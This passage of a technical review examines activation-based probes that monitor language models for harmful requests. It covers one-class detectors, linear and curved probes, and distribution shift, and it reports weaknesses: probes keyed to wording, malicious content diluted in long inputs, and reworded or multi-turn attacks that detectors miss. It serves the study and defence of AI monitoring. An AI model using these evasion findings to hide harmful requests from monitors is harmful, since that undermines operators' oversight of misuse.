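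The rule separates the classes poorly when the harmful class is shifted in one direction. For Gaussian benign activations in d dimensions, D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), and a shift of Δ adds Δ² to the mean. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 3 raises the mean by 9, but the standard deviation is 91, so the AUROC is only 0.53. LDA with the true mean difference would reach 0.98. Keeping only 50 dimensions raises the one-class AUROC to about 0.72 if they contain the whole shift, but a builder can't check this without harmful examples.

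LatentBiopsy reduces the activation to a single number. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, takes the last-token activations of 200 benign Alpaca prompts and finds their leading principal component c. For a new prompt he computes the angle

θ(x) = arccos(x·c / |x|)

and flags the prompt if θ is unusually large or unusually small for benign text. He tested the method on six versions of two small Qwen models, including versions altered so that they could not refuse requests. The AUROC for AdvBench against held-out Alpaca prompts was 0.937 to 0.964, and removing refusal changed it by at most 0.005. Adding the angles to second, third and fourth components made detection worse at every layer. The method was not entirely free of harmful data, because he used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer.

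The harmful prompts in this experiment had tightly clustered angles, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with about 0.27 for benign prompts. In the Qwen3.5 models, the harmful mean was about 1.80 and the benign mean about 1.17, a gap of 2.3 benign standard deviations. If the benign angles were Gaussian, a two-sided threshold at 1% FPR would be 2.6 standard deviations from the benign mean and would catch fewer than one harmful prompt in ten. A rule with access to harmful examples could instead flag only angles between 1.72 and 1.88. With a harmful standard deviation of 0.03, that band would catch about 99% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1.7%.

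Llorente-Saguer does not report LatentBiopsy's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, but his precision figures imply that it falsely flagged 7% to 13% of Alpaca prompts when it caught 90% of harmful prompts.

Final punctuation, which alone almost separates AdvBench from Alpaca, may explain part of the result. The description of LatentBiopsy includes no step to remove it, and the method uses only the last token. If most harmful prompts ended with the same token, their angles would be similar regardless of their content. In his later study of 12 models, Llorente-Saguer tested related one-class scores on prompts without final punctuation and reported AUROCs below 0.78 and TPRs below 5% at 1% FPR in every model. That study also pooled the tokens differently and measured the angle from the benign mean, so it does not directly test LatentBiopsy.

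A one-class rule also flags unusual benign text, because it measures only distance from ordinary text. Suppose benign activations form a round cloud in 100 dimensions, and a new group of harmless users writes in a language that shifts the activations by 10 standard deviations. D² then averages about 200, well above the 1% threshold of 136, and the rule flags almost all of their text. A shift perpendicular to w would not affect a linear probe.

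LatentBiopsy separated XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts from AdvBench prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. In the Qwen3.5 models, the XSTest prompts even scored as less unusual than ordinary Alpaca prompts. But most XSTest prompts are questions, so the final token could have contributed to the separation here too.

### Choosing between a linear and a curved probe

The fairest comparison uses a curved probe that includes the linear one as a special case, such as a low-rank quadratic with its own penalty on U and V. A strong enough penalty on U and V reduces the quadratic to the linear probe. Both probes should have the same training texts, the same penalty on w and an equally thorough search for the best settings. A penalty alone improved logistic regression on the paired hallucination data, so a curved probe with a tuned penalty could have seemed better than an untuned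 linear one even if the curvature didn't help.

The builder should then test both probes on sources not used for fitting or tuning. In Qwen3-30B, the polynomial's gain of 1.85 points on validation prompts almost disappeared on the test prompts. High-degree terms are particularly risky on unfamiliar text, because doubling the length of an activation vector multiplies a degree-5 term by 32.

Each probe needs its own threshold, set on separate benign texts at the false positive rate the operator intends to use. At a default threshold of 0.5, one probe can be more accurate than another because the threshold suits it better, even if its boundary is no better. If the intended false positive rate is low, the linear candidates should include Σ0⁻¹δ as well as LDA.

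The final step is to compare how many positives each probe catches that the other misses. Suppose that, out of 300 harmful texts, the curved probe catches 20 that the linear probe misses, and the linear probe catches 8 that the curved probe misses. The curved probe's gain is then 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8. This standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the thresholds. To include it, the builder can repeatedly resample the benign and harmful texts, resetting both thresholds each time. If the gain is not clear on the held-out sources, the linear probe is the better choice, because it has fewer ways to fail on new text.

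### Does a flexible probe read the model or learn the task?

A common objection to curved probes is that a flexible enough classifier can learn the task from its labels, even if the language model never computed the answer. The activations still contain much of the information in the original text, so a large network trained on them could learn to classify harmful text itself. High accuracy would then be weak evidence about what the language model represents.

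In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing for this by giving each word a random label and training the probe to predict it. The language model cannot have represented these labels, so any accuracy comes from the probe's ability to memorise. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on the random one. Oldfield and colleagues credit Pimentel and colleagues with another suggestion, which is to judge a probe's accuracy as a function of its complexity.

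The objection also applies to linear probes, which can fit even random labels when there are fewer texts than dimensions. A successful linear probe also does not identify a unique feature of the model. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer found two directions for harmful intent from activations at the same layer, one using the maximum over tokens and the other using the last token. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each still separated harmful from benign prompts when he applied it to the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

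Polynomial probes let researchers calculate how much each pair of neurons adds to the score. Oldfield and colleagues found that, for a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the most influential pairs in Gemma each added about 0.005 to a total score of 18.11. These contributions describe the probe's arithmetic exactly, but they do not show that the language model combines the same neurons when it processes the prompt.

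For someone who only needs a detector, it does not matter whether the model computed the concept or the probe learned it, as long as the probe works on new sources. But a probe that learns the task from its training texts can also learn their accidental features, such as a final full stop. One check is to train the same curved probe on the model's input embeddings, the token vectors before the first block. If it detects harmful requests equally well there, the later layers add little, and a separate text classifier may be enough, without access to the model.

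## When the data change after training

A probe's weights and threshold stay fixed after training, but the texts it scores can change. The class means can move, the covariances can change, or the probe may have relied on a cue, such as an alarming word, that no longer correlates with the concept. Choosing a new threshold corrects only some of the resulting errors.

### What a new threshold can repair

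How well a fixed w ranks new texts depends on its SNR on the new data,

SNR = w·δ_new / √(wᵀΣ_new w),

where δ_new is the new mean difference and Σ_new is the new equally weighted pooled covariance. For Gaussian scores, the AUROC is still Φ(SNR/√2). The threshold does not appear in either formula, so moving it cannot improve the ranking.

The table shows this for the LDA probe from the earlier two-coordinate example, with w = (0.5, 4), δ = (2, 1) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). The original threshold of 5.2 gives a 1% FPR. The second coordinate now represents the cue, which appears in the harmful training texts but not in the benign ones.

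| Change | SNR | AUROC | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | TPR, new threshold at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 0.94 | 1% | 46% | 46% |
| Both means move by (0, 0.5) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 7.6% | 79% | 46% |
| Cue's standard deviation doubles | 1.21 | 0.80 | 10% | 48% | 13% |
| Harmful texts lose the cue | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Benign texts gain the cue | 0.45 | 0.62 | 30% | 46% | 3% |
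| Harmful texts have the opposite cue | −1.34 | 0.17 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If both class means move by the same vector, as they might under a new chat format, their difference δ is unchanged. False alarms rise, but resetting the threshold on new benign texts fully restores the probe's performance.

If the covariance changes, a new threshold restores the false positive rate but not the detection rate. Refitting LDA to the new covariance would only raise the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 13% to 18%, because most of the loss comes from greater overlap between the classes. The original LDA probe also loses its advantage over the difference-in-means probe, as both now have an SNR of 1.21. If the cue's standard deviation quadrupled instead, the original LDA probe would have an SNR of 0.62 and the difference-in-means probe 1.12. A covariance correction that helps on the training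 data can therefore hurt on data with a different covariance.

If the cue no longer correlates with harm, a new threshold does not help. When harmful texts lose the cue, an operator who checks only benign scores would miss the drop in the true positive rate from 46% to 3%, because the false positive rate stays at 1%.

### A cosine weighted by covariance

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine between their weight vectors. This can mislead, because it counts directions in which the activations hardly vary as much as those in which they vary widely. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by covariance instead:

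c(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

Here u is a probe trained on other data, v is a reference probe trained on the new data, and Σ is the total covariance of the new data, including the gap between the class means. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores across the new texts.

To see why c tracks AUROC, let s be the SNR of u on the new data and Δ the highest SNR any linear probe can reach there. If the classes are balanced and the reference is the LDA probe, then

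c = (s/Δ) √((1 + Δ²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as Δ grows. This is an S-shaped function of s, and so is the AUROC, Φ(s/√2). Both level off as s increases, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56c. At s = 1, for example, c is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, while the line gives 0.75. At s = 2, c is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.92, while the line gives 0.90.

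Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. They used half of each target dataset to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure AUROC. On the truthfulness data in Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained only 44%. Across the eight combinations of model, layer and task type tested, R² ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for the weighted cosine and from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary one.

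The relationship weakens when its assumptions fail. On the same truthfulness data, using the pooled covariance instead of the total covariance gave an R² of 0.83, not much better than the 0.79 for a difference-in-means reference. Using only the variances, without the correlations, lowered R² to 0.44 on this data and to 0.002 on the general language tasks. In simulations, R² fell to 0.67 when tasks had class separations between 0.1 and 2, because each task then had its own slope. R² fell to 0.84 when the share of positives varied between 50% and 0.4%, which is a concern for monitors because positives are rare in their data.

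The method also needs labelled examples of the new data. Anyone with enough examples to train the reference probe could measure the old probe's AUROC directly, or use the reference probe instead. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction without labels, but leave that to future work.

### Are the class separations inflated?

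The theory predicts a common slope for all tasks only if Δ is large. Ying and colleagues estimate Δ at 22 to 2,725 and calculate that every slope should be within 0.5% of the limit. But their estimates of Δ are probably inflated because the training sets were small. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, while the training sets for its probes have at most about 4,000 texts, and the smallest has fewer than 200.

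The probes' AUROC on the kind of data they were trained on suggests more plausible values of Δ. All the probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95, which corresponds to an SNR of 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to an SNR of 4.4. If Δ were in this range, the slopes would be 9% to 24% below the limit.

Overfitting may also explain why the straight line fits so well. If the reference probe fits the labels perfectly, giving all training texts in a class the same score, c is the correlation between the other probe's scores and the class labels. With balanced classes, that correlation is exactly s/√(4 + s²), whatever the true Δ. Here c measures how well the other probe performs on one half of a dataset, and should therefore predict its performance on the other half. The same is approximately true when the reference probe is strongly overfitted. The measured R² is still valid, because the AUROCs came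 from separate texts, but it is weaker support for the theory.

### Hallucination probes on other datasets

Lee and colleagues found that their hallucination probes worked well within each dataset but did not transfer to the others. The mean differences from their three datasets were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.12, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Sampling noise does not explain the low overlap, because the mean differences from two separate sets of TruthfulQA question categories had a cosine of 0.85.

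They suggest that each dataset contains a different kind of hallucination, with its own direction. The TruthfulQA split supports this only weakly, because the two halves also share a format and a method of construction. A direction that partly reflected those features would also give a high cosine.

The measured transfer was also poor, although a low ordinary cosine does not prove that a probe will transfer poorly. In Mistral-7B, probes adapted to a new dataset using 500 of its labelled examples had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

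The probes also failed when the model wrote the answers itself. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues computed the mean difference from ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated answers and applied it to answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477. With this many examples the standard error is about 0.02, so the probe did no better than guessing. The mean difference for the generated answers had a cosine of −0.095 with the original one. The pilot used one model and one dataset, but it tested the probe on model-generated answers, which are what a deployed hallucination detector has to classify.

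### Probes that respond to wording

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes for malicious requests detect harmful meaning or only typical wording. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that maximize the margin between classes, on the last token's final-layer activations in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes caught 0% to 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, neither of which was used for training. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

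These results were measured at a fixed threshold, but a badly placed threshold cannot explain all of them. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of harmless Dolly prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly prompts and no HarmBench prompts. Reaching a 1% FPR would require a stricter threshold, which would also catch no HarmBench prompts.

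Wang and colleagues then ran several controls.

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier based on words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. The original test could therefore be passed without understanding the requests.
- **Harmless replacements.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, for example turning a request to make a bomb into one to make bread, and kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results.
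- **Rephrasing.** When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.
- **Alarming words.** The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about killing a Python process.

Switching to another layer, to logistic regression, or to a small neural network did not solve the problem. The controls show that phrasing strongly affects the score, but the paraphrases may have changed other features too. Rewording harmful prompts without changing their intent would show whether phrasing alone can also hide a harmful request.

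When asked directly, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts from four of the datasets. The failure therefore does not show that the models lack the concept. They may compute it only after being asked, or the training data may not have isolated it.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even larger failure. In several models, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes then ranked most benign prompts above malicious ones, as in the last row of the earlier table, whereas probes that had only lost their information would have scored about 0.5. Some other feature must have separated the classes in the opposite direction, and removing the words may have created it. The paper also finds further weaknesses when benign and malicious prompts share a vocabulary.

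Individual words cause false alarms even when the training data include many harmless technical conversations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* attributes this partly to pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. It instead averages token scores within 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest window scores, so that one alarming term has less influence. A training penalty also discourages isolated score spikes in harmless conversations. On biological-weapons data with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982. The paper reports a relative gain of about 36% in TPR at 1% FPR.

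The new probe still performed poorly on harmless specialist conversations. Its log-space AUROC was 0.96 when the negatives were everyday chats but only 0.68 when both classes were conversations about biology. The best competing probe scored 0.54 on the biology conversations.

The same study has some evidence that probes can detect more than surface wording. Its probe had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on enciphered text. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the AUROC rose to as much as 0.99 without retraining the probe. The probe must have responded to something the model had decoded, although that could have been the sensitive words themselves.

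### Why a covariance correction does not fix a wrong cue

If every harmful training text contains an alarming word and no benign one does, the word separates the classes with little variation within either, so LDA gives this feature a large weight. A more accurate covariance estimate would not reduce that weight, because the feature is reliable in the training data. QDA has the same problem, since it too uses only the means and covariances of the training classes.

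If harmful intent and alarming words always occur together in the training texts, the activations and labels are the same whichever one the builder wants the probe to detect. No fitting method can then distinguish the two, and more texts from the same source would not help. The builder needs texts that contain one without the other.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose a share q of each training class has the other class's cue. The gap in the second coordinate then shrinks to 1 − 2q, and its variance grows to 0.25 + q(1 − q). If harmful texts lose the cue when the probe is used, the original probe has an AUROC of 0.62. Refitting with q = 10% raises it to 0.68, and q = 25% raises it to 0.73. With q = 50%, the cue gets no weight and the AUROC is 0.76, the highest value possible from the first coordinate alone. A few counterexamples help, but LDA keeps using the cue as long as it predicts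 the label in training.

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a training method based on this idea, using contrasting pairs of prompts. In a pilot, probes trained this way did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary. However, the pairs can remove only the cues their builder thinks to balance, so the probe may still rely on others.

### Long inputs to Gemini

Of the changes Kramár and colleagues studied, longer inputs caused the most trouble. They trained probes on short prompts to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built these inputs by combining ordinary or harmful requests with large amounts of code, placing the harmful requests at the start, at the end or before the last code repository.

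A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. If a harmful request takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens, it gets about 0.02% of the weight in the average. The gap between the two classes' mean scores, w·δ_new, therefore nearly disappears, while the surrounding code still makes scores vary between inputs.

Taking the maximum of a moving average avoids this dilution but produces many more false alarms. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The basic version missed 88% of long attacks because its weights must add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can take most of the weight. Kramár and colleagues attribute the probe's trouble with long inputs to excessive false alarms, but in their main results it flagged none of the harmless long inputs.

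The probe selected for further tests first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched about 2,500 designs.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
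|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention within windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

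The last column averages the errors over all the test sets, including some not shown, and gives false alarms on ordinary harmless inputs ten times the weight of missed attacks. All the probes used a single threshold chosen without long inputs, so a separate threshold for long inputs might reduce the moving-average probe's false alarms. It would not help with harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, 75% of which that probe flagged.

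Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe performed nearly as well without that expense. In resampling tests that kept the best of 100 training runs for each design, it beat both linear probes every time and the basic attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. Its differences from the AlphaEvolve design were not statistically significant.

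The choice of design affected the weighted error much more than the choice of training run. In typical runs, the error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. Choosing the best of 100 runs lowered the error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 63% for the mean linear probe. It missed 2.4% of requests altered with known jailbreak methods, but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.
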